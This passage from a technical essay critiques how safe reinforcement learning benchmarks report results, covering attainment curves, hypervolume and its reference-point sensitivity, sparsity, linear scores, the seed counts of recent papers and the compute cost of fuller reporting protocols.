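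A better plot for a safe reinforcement learning benchmark shows the average return and cost at every setting, including the dominated ones, because users need to know if a cost limit of 20 produces a worse result than a limit of 15.

### Attainment curves

Error bars on separate points don't show how much the whole front could vary. Attainment curves do. Treat each seed's runs across all settings as one complete sweep. For sweep i, let F_i(c) be the highest return among its points with a cost of at most c:

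$$F_i(c) = \max\{\,r : (c', r) \text{ is a point in sweep } i \text{ and } c' \le c\,\}.$$

The 50% attainment curve shows, at each cost c, the highest return that at least half of the sweeps reached. Other percentages work the same way. Suppose a researcher trains at three limits with three seeds and gets these invented results, written as (cost, return):

- Sweep 1: (12, 15), (24, 22), (36, 27)
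- Sweep 2: (16, 17), (27, 24), (33, 25)
- Sweep 3: (9, 11), (22, 20), (38, 29)

| Permitted cost | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Reached by at least two | Reached by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | none | 11 | 11 | none |
| 25 | 22 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 40 | 27 | 25 | 29 | 27 | 25 |

Averaging the middle points would give a return of 22 at a cost of 24.3, which appears safe under a limit of 25. The attainment curve gives a return of 20 at that limit, because the middle run of sweep 2 exceeded 25 and the curve uses that sweep's more cautious policy instead. Small differences in cost also affect a curve less than a pass-or-fail test. The 0.2 difference that decided the Point Goal result in CRAX would only shift part of a curve slightly.

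These curves describe the spread between sweeps and are not confidence intervals. A confidence interval for the median curve at a cost c chosen in advance can be read from the sorted values of F_i(c). With ten sweeps, the range from the second lowest to the second highest contains the true median at least 97.9% of the time. With five sweeps, even the full range guarantees only 93.75%. A bootstrap that resamples whole sweeps can put a band around the entire curve, but like any bootstrap, it is unreliable with few seeds.

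Each F_i(c) is also a maximum over measured points, so it is biased upwards like a selected checkpoint's score and needs the same correction with fresh episodes.

### Does only one point matter?

Ray and colleagues give a reason to ignore most of the front. They argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The cost limit marks this point, and standard multi-objective methods have no equivalent. On this view, a user with a cost limit of 25 gains nothing from knowing a method's return at a cost of 10 or 100.

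A user with a known cost limit may need only the point at that limit, but a benchmark's limit is rarely the user's. Safety Gym defines costs but sets no limit, and Ray and colleagues say that choosing one is up to the system's designer. The HASARD paper explains that its default limits are meant to make the tasks challenging while leaving some room for error, and that real requirements range from those of self-driving cars to those of nuclear reactors. Different users therefore need different points, which a front provides.

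When an application fixes the limit, tracing a full front is a poor use of training runs. The λ sweep by Spoor and colleagues took 250 runs per task. Using all 250 at the required limit would reduce the standard error there to one fifth of its value with ten runs. For a general benchmark, a reasonable compromise is to test two or three limits where the front has different slopes, provided each limit has enough seeds to distinguish the methods.

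## Hypervolume and other single-number summaries of a front

A benchmark with 24 tasks and eight methods would produce 192 return-cost fronts, too many to compare by eye. Researchers therefore often reduce each front to one number, usually its hypervolume, the area that the front dominates. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes hypervolume as arguably the most commonly reported measure in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once.

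### Computing the area

Suppose front A has two policies, one with a cost of 5 and a return of 10, and one with a cost of 25 and a return of 30. Front B also has two, one with a cost of 15 and a return of 24, and one with a cost of 25 and a return of 26. To compute a front's hypervolume, which is an area here, a researcher has to choose a reference point, made up of a reference return r₀ and a maximum cost c_max. Return below r₀ adds no area, and neither do policies with a cost above c_max.

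Let F(c) be the highest return among the front's policies with a cost of at most c. The hypervolume is

$$H = \int_0^{c_{\max}} \max\big(F(c) - r_0,\; 0\big)\, dc,$$

where the integrand is zero at limits that no policy meets. F is a staircase, so the area is a sum of rectangles. The table uses a reference return of 0.

| Cost limits | Best return, A | Area, A | Best return, B | Area, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
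| 0 to 5 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 100 | none | 0 |
| 15 to 25 | 10 | 100 | 24 | 240 |
| 25 to 30 | 30 | 150 | 26 | 130 |
| **Total up to 30** | | **350** | | **370** |
| 30 to 50 | 30 | 600 | 26 | 520 |
| **Total up to 50** | | **950** | | **890** |

B wins if the maximum cost is 30, and A wins if it is 50. The two fronts tie at 35.

### An average over cost limits

Suppose users' cost limits are spread evenly between 0 and c_max, and each user picks the policy with the highest return within their limit. Their average return above r₀ is then H/c_max, the area divided by the maximum cost. With a maximum cost of 30, this average is 11.7 for A and 12.3 for B. With a maximum of 50, it is 19.0 for A and 17.8 for B.

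Choosing the maximum cost therefore means deciding which cost limits matter. Raising it from 30 to 50 adds users whose limits are between 30 and 50, all of whom prefer A. If nobody would accept a cost above 25, these users don't exist, but limits above 25 still contribute 750 of A's 950 points.

Choosing the reference return r₀ also involves a judgment, because r₀ is the value assigned to a user whose limit no policy meets. Setting r₀ to 0 treats having no usable policy as equivalent to having one that earns nothing. If having no usable policy is much worse, r₀ should be lower.

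*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, computes a normalized hypervolume by drawing 200,000 random points in the space of possible scores and counting how many the front dominates. For return and cost, the fraction dominated is the chance that a method can meet a randomly drawn cost limit and required return. If both are drawn from 0 to 30, the chance is 39% for A and 41% for B.

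Users who know which limits they care about can replace the even spread with their own weights:

$$H_w = \int_0^{c_{\max}} w(c)\, \max\big(F(c) - r_0,\; 0\big)\, dc, \qquad \int_0^{c_{\max}} w(c)\, dc = 1.$$

If half the users have a limit of 20 and half have a limit of 25, A scores 20 and B scores 25. If all users have a limit of 25, A scores 30 and B scores 26, which are their best returns at that limit.

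A common complaint is that hypervolume is hard to interpret. *PRISM* (2026) notes that its values have no direct link to any notion of utility, and *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) notes that hypervolume can change without a significant change in expected utility. The complaint is weaker for return and cost, because the average over cost limits is an expected utility for users with hard limits. It still applies when the published number is an area that hasn't been divided by the range of limits, or when the reference point doesn't match any plausible group of users.

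### Other choices that change the winner

The next table recomputes the averages for A and B under different assumptions. Each row changes only the stated choice from the first row.

| Choice | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cost 30, reference return 0 | 11.7 | 12.3 | B |
| Reference return −10 | 20.0 | 17.3 | A |
| Limits spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 30 | 6.3 | 5.0 | A |
| Random mixtures of a front's policies allowed | 18.3 | 12.7 | A |
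| Reference point taken from the combined front | 0 | 5.6 | B |

Lowering the reference return helps A because A has a policy for limits between 5 and 15 and B has none. The log scale also helps A because it gives more weight to strict limits. Multiplying every cost, including the maximum cost, by a constant would not change the ranking on one task, but it would change how much that task contributes to a total over several tasks.

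The CMDP allows random mixtures of policies, which help A because its two policies are far apart. For example, a mixture of the two reaches a return of 20 at a cost of 15, while the staircase gives A a return of only 10 at that cost. The staircase is the better choice for a user who will deploy one fixed policy.

When the reference point is very far from the front, the front's extremes dominate the score. *PRISM* sets the reference to −100 for every objective in every environment. If cost is treated as a negative reward, this means a reference return of −100 and a maximum cost of 100. A would then score 11,950 and B 10,690, and about 80% of A's score would come from simply having a policy that stays within the limit and has a return of at least 0.

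The last row of the table uses a rule from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The rule is to pool the fronts of all methods, remove the dominated points, and set the reference to the worst value of each objective among the remaining points. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it gives no area to the points at the two ends of the combined front. Both of those points belong to A here, so A scores zero although none of its policies is dominated. The rule also makes a method's score depend on the other methods being compared. Adding a third method with a cost of 1 and a return of 2 would lower the reference return to 2 and raise A's area from 0 to 160.

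The maximum cost can decide real comparisons as well. In the racing results of Tetteh and Fleming, the baseline had about twice the return of the new method and about twice the cost. Those results give these averages over limits:

| Maximum cost | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 11.9 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 37.9 | 24.6 |

The new method scores higher than the baseline if the maximum cost is below about 59, and lower if it is above that. These scores have the same weaknesses as the original comparison.

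### Hypervolume in constrained tasks

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA, which trains one policy to follow a user's weights for several rewards, on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In two of them, a robot has to reach goals and save energy while keeping collisions with obstacles under a limit. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on all four tasks and met every constraint. Two of the three competing methods broke a constraint on at least one task.

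This hypervolume has only rewards as axes, not cost. Kim and colleagues run the policy with a range of weights, discard every result that exceeds a cost limit, and compute the area from the rest. The score therefore doesn't show how much return would be lost under a stricter limit, and it still depends on the usual pass-or-fail test. If the limit is 25, a result with a measured cost of 25.1 is dropped from the front, which may shrink the area sharply. In their plots for legged robots, the shaded band shows a quarter of a standard deviation over five seeds. A 95% t-interval would be about five times as wide.

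Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, used a normalized hypervolume to compare agents that tune a simulated particle accelerator. The agents try to reduce both heat and the rate of faults that shut off the beam, while keeping the energy gain within a narrow band. The researchers ran each agent with 500 different weightings of heat and faults, kept the settings within the energy band, and computed

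$$\text{NH} = 100 \times \frac{H}{A},$$

where A is the area of the rectangle between the reference point and an ideal point. On the largest problem, with 197 components to tune, the standard algorithm TD3 scored 36.3 and their best new method scored 60.4.

These scores use bounds that Colen and colleagues chose for this problem after TD3 scored 0 with the bounds from earlier work. The change made the comparison more informative, since a zero doesn't show how far TD3 fell short, and their method leads under either set of bounds. But the size of the lead depends on the bounds, which they chose after seeing the results. The score also depends on the ideal point. With a maximum cost of 30, front A would score 39 if the ideal return were 30 and 29 if it were 40. So an agent that scores 75 on one task and 60 on another didn't necessarily do better on the first.

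### Dominance and its limits

The strongest argument for hypervolume is that if one front dominates another, it has a larger hypervolume, provided the improvement lies within the bounds set by the reference point. *LEMUR* (2026) calls hypervolume the only common measure with this property. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) names one other, IGD+, but that requires an approximation of the true best front, which researchers rarely have.

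B's larger area at a maximum cost of 30 does not mean that it dominates A. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the information in hypervolume "rather limited". We can be certain that a method has recovered the whole front, except for end points that contribute no area, only when the area reaches its maximum. A partly trained agent is far below that maximum.

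Hypervolume also can't show whether users can control the agent. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared an agent that receives the user's weights with a PPO agent that ignores them. The table shows the hypervolumes of both agents on three games with three objectives each.

| Game | PPO, ignores weights | Agent that receives weights |
|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.330 | 0.365 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 1.021 |
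| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.428 |

PPO scores highest in two of the three games. With the normalization and reference point used, the largest possible score is 1.1³, or 1.331, so PPO on MOBA came close to the best result on all three objectives. Its high score is a fair measure of performance, because a user would be better off with it whatever weights they put on the objectives. The score is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that the agent adapts to users.

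De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring control separately, by the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return the agent earns for it. The equivalent in safe reinforcement learning is whether the measured cost follows the cost limit. With few limits, the gap between measured cost and limit is easier to interpret than a correlation. A hypervolume computed from measured costs would not show that Tetteh and Fleming's baseline barely responded to its limit.

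### Noise enlarges the front

Pooling runs from different seeds inflates a front's area because the front keeps the luckiest results. The three invented sweeps from the discussion of attainment curves each use one seed and three cost limits. With a maximum cost of 40 and a reference return of 0, their average returns over limits are 13.8, 12.7 and 13.0, with a mean of 13.2. Pooling all nine points into one front gives 15.8, which is 20% above that mean and higher than any single sweep.

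Averaging return and cost at each setting before building the front gives 13.5. This removes most of the bias, but some remains when several settings perform similarly and the front keeps whichever scored best by chance. *MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, where one outlier with high scores on every objective determines almost the whole area.

Branke measured how noise affects other summaries of a front. One of them, R2, averages the best score under each of many possible user preferences, and lower is better. As measurement noise grew from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 improved from 12.7 to 7.1, although the solutions were the same. Branke corrects this by having each imagined user choose a solution by its noisy measurements, then scoring that choice by its true values. The corrected R2 worsened, as it should, from 13.0 to 13.4 as noise increased.

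Branke leaves the equivalent for hypervolume to future work, but a simple version is possible for return and cost. For each cost limit c, the evaluator chooses the policy with the highest measured return among those with a measured cost of at most c, then runs it on fresh episodes. The score at c is the policy's fresh return if its fresh cost is also at most c, and the reference return otherwise. Averaging these scores over limits gives a summary that lucky selection can't inflate. Policies whose cost is very close to c will still pass or fail by chance, but each affects only a small range of limits.

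### An interval for the area

Error bars on the individual points don't translate directly into an interval for the area, because a change in one point can make another dominated. A bootstrap handles this by rebuilding the front each time:

1. Fix the reference return and the maximum cost before looking at the results.
2. For each method, draw as many seeds as it has, with replacement. Keep each seed's returns and costs at all settings together.
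3. Average return and cost at each setting over the drawn seeds.
4. Remove dominated points and compute the hypervolume of the new front.
5. Subtract one method's score from the other's, using the same drawn seeds for both if they share seeds.
6. Repeat thousands of times and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences.

If the reference point comes from the data, as in Kim and colleagues' rule, the researcher must also recompute it in step 4. If the runs at different settings are independent, the researcher can resample each setting separately.

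Like other bootstrap intervals, this interval is too narrow when there are few seeds. When every seed has a complete sweep, a researcher can instead compute one hypervolume per sweep and use a t-interval. For the three sweeps above, the 95% t-interval is 11.7 to 14.6, which excludes the pooled score of 15.8. This t-interval describes the average hypervolume for someone who trains one policy per limit.

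### Sparsity

Because equal areas can come from very different fronts, researchers often report sparsity as well. It sorts the n points of a front by each objective and averages the squared gaps between neighbours. For return and cost,

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Big[(c_{i+1}-c_i)^2 + (r_{i+1}-r_i)^2\Big].$$

Lower sparsity is supposed to be better because it lets users choose between closely spaced policies. Front A has a sparsity of 800 and front B has a sparsity of 104.

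Adding a useful policy can worsen a front's sparsity. Giving B a cautious policy with a cost of 1 and a return of 3 would serve users whose limits B could not meet, but would raise its sparsity from 104 to about 370. Conversely, *LEMUR* warns that a front that collapses to a single solution gets a low, seemingly good sparsity. In every game that de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested, the agent that received weights had the worst sparsity because its policies differed more.

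Kim and colleagues divide each gap by the front's range, so that wider fronts are not automatically sparser. Every front with two points then scores 2, and one with n evenly spaced points scores 2/(n − 1)². The score therefore depends heavily on how many settings the researcher tried. A list of the cost limits at which a method has a policy is easier to understand.

### Expected utility and linear scores

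Expected utility averages over users who weigh objectives differently. For a linear trade-off between normalized return R̃ and normalized cost C̃, it is the average over α of the highest value of αR̃ − (1 − α)C̃ on the front. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that expected utility needs no reference point, unlike hypervolume. But it does need a scale for each objective and a distribution of weights, which are also claims about users. If return and cost are both divided by 30 and α is spread evenly from 0 to 1, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.16. A therefore has the higher expected utility, although B has the larger hypervolume at a maximum cost of 30.

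Expected utility has two versions. The one above assumes that users pick the best policy on the front. The other uses the policy the agent produces when given a user's weights, so it also penalizes an agent that responds badly to those weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues criticize the first version for overstating the utility that users of such an agent would get.

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, use a linear score to compare safe reinforcement learning methods on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants and managing stock. Each method contributes one point per task. They first remove methods that another method beats on both return and cost. They then scale return and cost to between 0 and 1 within each task and compute

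$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}$$

for 101 values of α from 0 to 1. The method with the highest score at the largest number of values is the best-performing method for that task. TRPO-Lagrangian was best on three tasks, more than any other method.

Ramanujam and colleagues also plot the score against α, which makes the trade-off visible, but this rule does not use the cost limit. CPO met the limit of 25 on four tasks and was never best, while SAC-Lagrangian met it on two and was best on two. Ramanujam and colleagues report feasibility separately and warn that normalization may shrink large differences in violations, which favours methods with high returns. For instance, if one method has a cost of 1,000 and the lowest cost is 0, costs of 20 and 100 become 0.02 and 0.10.

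Counting the values of α that each method wins can also divide wins between similar methods and change which method ranks first. Suppose three methods have normalized costs of 0, 0.3 and 1 and normalized returns of 0, 0.6 and 1. They win 34, 30 and 37 values of α, respectively, so the riskiest method ranks first. A fourth method with a cost of 0.9 and a return of 0.97 is almost a copy of the riskiest. When it is added, it wins 15 values, the riskiest method wins 24 and the middle one wins 28. The most cautious method still wins 34, so it now ranks first despite having the lowest return.

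### How a linear score overlooks a useful method

If three methods have costs of 5, 15 and 25 and returns of 10, 18 and 30, none dominates another. Under a cost limit between 15 and 25, the middle method is best, since its return is 18 and the only other feasible method has a return of 10.

Under the SafeOR-Gym rule, the middle method never scores highest, whatever the value of α. Its normalized cost is 0.5 and its normalized return is 0.4. It comes closest at α = 0.5, where it scores −0.05 and the other two score 0. A straight line between the outer two methods reaches a return of 20 at the middle method's cost of 15, while the middle method's return is only 18, so for any fixed weight on cost, at least one of the outer methods is better. The middle method does increase the hypervolume, by an area of 80.

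The linear score is wrong for users who need the middle method because they have to deploy a single policy with a cost below 20, but not for users who can switch at random between the outer two methods. Most benchmark rules fit the single-policy case, because they compare each method with a fixed limit.

### A headline number or a supplement?

Hypervolume is a reasonable headline number when a paper claims that a method gives better returns across a stated range of cost limits. A paper about an agent that accepts any limit as an input makes this claim, and a single return at d = 25 would not test it. A paper that reports hypervolume for this purpose should divide the area by the maximum cost, justify the range of limits, and give an interval for the difference between methods.

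Most safe reinforcement learning benchmarks should report hypervolume only as a supplement. If an application has a strict cost limit, an agent's success at other limits doesn't make up for failing at that one. Maguire, Hardcastle and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about alloy design in *Good Enough is Better*, noting that a Pareto-optimal alloy can still fail a minimum requirement. In their tests, searching directly for any alloy that met every requirement found a usable one sooner than optimizing the trade-offs did. For a safe agent, the equivalent is to check its return and cost at the required limit.

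Researchers who report hypervolume can reduce its dependence on the maximum cost by plotting H/c_max for a range of maximum costs. For fronts A and B, the curves would cross at a maximum cost of 35, and readers could see which method suits the limits they consider plausible. Publishing the return and cost of every run at every setting would also let readers apply their own weights.

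## What recent papers report and what fuller reporting costs

Narrow confidence intervals and return-cost fronts both require many training runs. Recent papers vary widely in how many runs they include, and the compute needed to add more depends mainly on the simulator.

### Nine papers from 2025 and 2026

Each of the nine papers in the next table publishes numbers that let readers check at least one of the choices discussed above. Some stand out for their detail and others for a visible weakness, so this is a convenience sample. Even a random sample of nine would be a poor guide to the field, because if two of the nine followed some practice, the 95% confidence interval for its share of all papers would run from 3% to 60%.

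| Paper | Runs per result | Spread reported | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues, CRAX | 10 | 95% intervals in figures, none in the detailed results table | 1 for all methods, 3 for PPO-Lagrangian |
| Tomilin and colleagues, HASARD | 5 | None in the main results table | 1 per task for all methods, 3 for PPO-Lagrangian |
| Spoor and colleagues | 10 | Standard deviations, with 95% intervals on fronts | 2 per task |
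| Ramanujam and colleagues | Not given with the results | Standard deviations over 10 evaluation episodes | 1 |
| Milosevic and colleagues | 5 on Safety-Gymnasium, 3 on walking models | Standard deviations | 1 |
| Yan | 3 | Standard deviations | 3 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 3 | Standard deviations | 1 per group of tasks |
| Yun and colleagues | 10 | 95% intervals | 1 (no violations allowed) |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 3 | Standard deviations | 1, plus 2 for the baseline with one run each |

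Three of the nine papers use ten runs per result, and none uses more in its main comparison. Only Spoor et al. and Yan tested every method at more than one cost limit.

Most of the planning problems in SafeOR-Gym are deterministic, and on these a policy that makes no random choices gets the same score in every episode. Ramanujam and colleagues take the small standard deviations there as a sign of consistent performance, but ten identical episodes are no evidence that a second training run would produce an equally good policy.

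The next table gives more detail on the first five papers.

| Paper | Policy scored | Settings of the baselines | Return-cost front | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAX | Final policy in the main text, training episodes in the appendix | Defaults, with sweeps on three tasks | No | Cumulative violation for four methods |
| HASARD | Average of the last ten data points | Mostly framework defaults | No | Training curves |
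| Spoor and colleagues | Average over the last 5% of training | Shared PPO settings, one PID setting | Yes, from 25 values of λ | None in the main text |
| Ramanujam and colleagues | Separate evaluation episodes | OmniSafe implementations | No, only non-dominated methods at one limit | Counts for each type of constraint |
| Milosevic and colleagues | Best of 500 evaluation points on the walking models | Same base algorithm as the main rival on the walking models | No | Curves for the walking models |

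A method's scores can differ greatly between training and evaluation. Ramanujam and colleagues compared each method's last training scores with its evaluation scores, and flagged differences of more than 100 that were also larger than 30%. At least one method had such a gap in six of the eight environments in their main results. Readers could badly misjudge a method if they don't know which kind of score a table contains.

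The walking results of Milosevic and colleagues raise a different problem. They trained simulated humans with up to 90 muscles and measured how closely the gait matched human data. They evaluated each agent every 200,000 steps over 100 million training steps, then reported results from the step with the best average over three seeds. On the 90-muscle model, their method peaked at 21 million steps and its rival, EWA, at 90 million, and they present this as their method reaching its best result earlier.

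An early peak is weak evidence of faster learning. If a method's true score stopped improving at 10 million steps, noise alone would determine where in the remaining 90 million steps the peak fell, and it would fall before 21 million about 12% of the time. The first step at which the average score passes a threshold fixed in advance would measure speed better.

### The price of a full protocol

A benchmark paper that compared six methods on eight tasks, at five cost limits, with ten seeds, would need 6 × 8 × 5 × 10 = 2,400 training runs. The table estimates how long these runs would take, using the training times published for five simulators.

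| Simulator | Time per run | Time for 2,400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| CRAX | 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor | 22 days |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 23 core-hours | 55,200 core-hours, or 144 days on 16 cores |
| SafeOR-Gym | 1.9 hours on one T4 graphics processor | 189 days |
| HASARD | 2 hours on one A100 graphics processor | 200 days |
| Hyfydy walking models | 27 hours on one RTX 2080 graphics processor | 7.5 years |

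The runs are independent, so ten machines would take a tenth of the time. The rows differ in hardware and training length, so they are useful for estimating what a research group would have to budget for, but not for comparing the simulators' efficiency.

The Safety-Gymnasium figure comes from Spoor and colleagues, who used about 57,000 core-hours for 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. It is based on the assumption that all six methods need as much compute as the versions of PPO that Spoor and colleagues ran. They used 2,000 of the runs, or about 46,000 core-hours, to produce their fronts and the other 480 to compare update rules.

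The CRAX figure is optimistic because thirteen minutes is the time for plain PPO, the simplest method, on Reacher Reach. SAC needs 41 minutes for the same 500 million steps, so if two of the six methods were as slow as SAC, the total would rise from 22 days to 37. Tomilin and colleagues give two weeks for their own full evaluation. If that covers all eight methods, 24 combinations of task and level, and ten seeds, each run would average 10.5 minutes, less than their plain PPO run took.

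CRAX gets its speed by simulating thousands of copies of a task at once. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory with more than 256 parallel copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid Velocity and about a million on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, although Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies.

The SafeOR-Gym figure is the average of the published training times across eight methods and eight environments, and the Hyfydy figure is the average across three walking models. Both are based on the assumption that each published time is for a single run.

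None of these totals includes tuning. Testing 11 settings per method with three seeds on three tasks, roughly as in the first CRAX sweep, would add 594 runs, or about 25%. Testing them on all eight tasks would add 66%.

### Tasks without a fast simulator

Not every experiment can move to a simulator like CRAX. Its physics engine does not yet support some types of collision, which rules out some scenarios. CRAX can produce camera images, but on five of its eight tasks, no method that Tomilin and colleagues tested learned a useful policy from them. Muscle models, power grids and chemical plants need their own simulators.

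A fast simulator may also give different results from the slow one. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on closely matched versions of Ant Velocity in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds each. Agents in both reached a return of about 3,000 with a cost near the limit of 25. But CRAX agents took about 1.0 million steps to get there, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the limit less on the way. Final scores may carry over between the two simulators, but we can't assume that measures of violations during training will.

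### What to ask of each paper

A standard could ask for different things from different papers, according to what they claim and what they can afford.

| Level | What it includes | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper | Number of runs started and finished; rule for choosing the policy; settings tried for each method; meaning of the error bars; interval for cost; fresh evaluation episodes | None |
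| Benchmark papers | At least ten seeds; equal tuning budgets; two or three limits for every method; a measure of violations during training | 960 runs for six methods, eight tasks and two limits, before tuning |
| Later analysis by anyone | Intervals for differences; joint resampling of return and cost; hypervolume for any reference point | None, if the data are public |

Fresh evaluation requires little extra simulation. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps each add 0.2% to the simulation in a CRAX run and 3% to that in a run by Spoor and colleagues. On a physical robot, however, a thousand episodes could take weeks.

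Adding a simple baseline that involves no learning also takes little extra work. In SafeOR-Gym's inventory task, Ramanujam and colleagues tested a rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level. It earned 10,949, within 3% of the optimum of 11,266 found by an optimization program, while the best learned policy earned 7,599. The comparison lists only return for the ordering rule, so it doesn't establish that the rule is equally safe, but it shows how much room the learned policies have to improve, which running more seeds would not have revealed.

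Benchmark papers can cut the protocol from 2,400 runs to 960 by using two limits instead of five. The 960 runs take about 22,000 core-hours on Safety-Gymnasium, or about nine days on CRAX at 13 minutes per run. Choosing the two limits may require a small pilot sweep.

### Releasing the score of every run

A table of average scores limits readers to the analysis its authors chose, but a file with one row per run would let them compute nearly every interval and summary discussed above. Every run, including failed ones, needs a row with the task and its version, method, settings, cost limit, seed, training step, return, cost and number of evaluation episodes.

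For the full protocol, such a file would have 2,400 rows. Publishing the code is useful but doesn't replace the file, because repeating the experiments of Spoor and colleagues from their code would take another 57,000 core-hours. A laptop could reanalyse 2,480 pairs of return and cost in seconds.

Some questions need more detail, and researchers have to decide what to save before training starts:

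- CVaR needs the cost of each evaluation episode. With 100 episodes per run, that is 240,000 numbers.
- Cumulative violation needs costs from throughout training. CRAX logs them every million steps, which gives 500 values per run.
- The longest unsafe stretch needs a record of which steps were unsafe.

No amount of saved data can show how a method would have behaved if trained with a different limit.

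Public scores also reduce the compute that later papers need. A group testing one new method with two limits, eight tasks and ten seeds needs 160 runs if it can reuse published scores for the baselines. That takes about 3,700 core-hours on Safety-Gymnasium, or ten days on 16 cores. Retraining five baselines as well would take six times as long. Reuse is fair only if the task version, training length and evaluation procedure match, so the group should rerun one baseline as a check.

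A drawback of open data is that anyone can search it for a summary that favours a preferred method. But other readers can run the same search and show that the ranking depends on the summary, which they can't do with averages alone.

### What conferences already ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. In the 2025 version, authors answer questions about whether they report suitable error bars, how they chose hyperparameters and how much computing each experiment used. They should say which source of variation the error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may answer "no" to a question and explain why.

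The earlier Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues used in the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, also includes items for reporting the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the range of hyperparameters considered.

These checklists are general, so they don't include questions about cost limits or violations during training. A researcher who used three seeds, tested one limit and reported the best checkpoint of each run could answer "yes" to every question about experiments. Adding a few questions specific to safe reinforcement learning would fix this without requiring new training runs.

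### Should fuller reporting be compulsory?

The most common worry is that a compulsory standard would exclude small groups. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, the full protocol on Safety-Gymnasium costs about $2,800, which is affordable for many laboratories but not for some students. Most groups could not afford the Hyfydy version. Requiring a set number of runs would also push researchers towards tasks with fast simulators, even when slower tasks are closer to real applications.

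This is a strong objection to a fixed minimum number of runs for every paper, but a weak one to compulsory disclosure, because stating that a result comes from three runs requires no extra runs. Small groups may even benefit from disclosure, since they could reuse the scores that larger groups publish. A paper with three seeds could still be published if its claims were limited to what three seeds can support.

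If a conference required ten seeds at a limit of 25, researchers could also start treating that standard as a target, tuning their methods to the limit without thinking about whether it makes sense. The limit has already spread this way from Safety Gym, where it meant 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. Ramanujam and colleagues use the same number as the threshold for power grids, inventories and compressor maintenance, where cost has different units. In the maintenance task, for example, one penalty grows exponentially with the repair time remaining when the agent interrupts a repair.

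Requiring a reason for each limit would help more than requiring a particular value. Benchmark organizers could also choose some of the test limits after researchers submit their methods, so that nobody could tune for those limits. This would work for any method that accepts a limit as an input.

A reporting standard is harder to apply to experiments on physical robots, because a robot may wear out or break and repeating a training run may expose people to the same danger again. Researchers with a single run can't estimate how much results vary between runs, whatever statistical method they use. They can still report every violation, describe each intervention by a human operator and test the finished policy many times. Sixty independent trials without a failure would support a failure rate below 5% for that policy under the test conditions. Those trials wouldn't measure the training method's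 reliability, so the paper should claim only that this policy worked.

A company with one legal limit may have no use for a Pareto front, and a rule requiring five limits would waste four fifths of its runs. A sensible rule would let researchers test a single limit when they can name the regulation or specification that sets it, and require several when the limit is only a benchmark's default.
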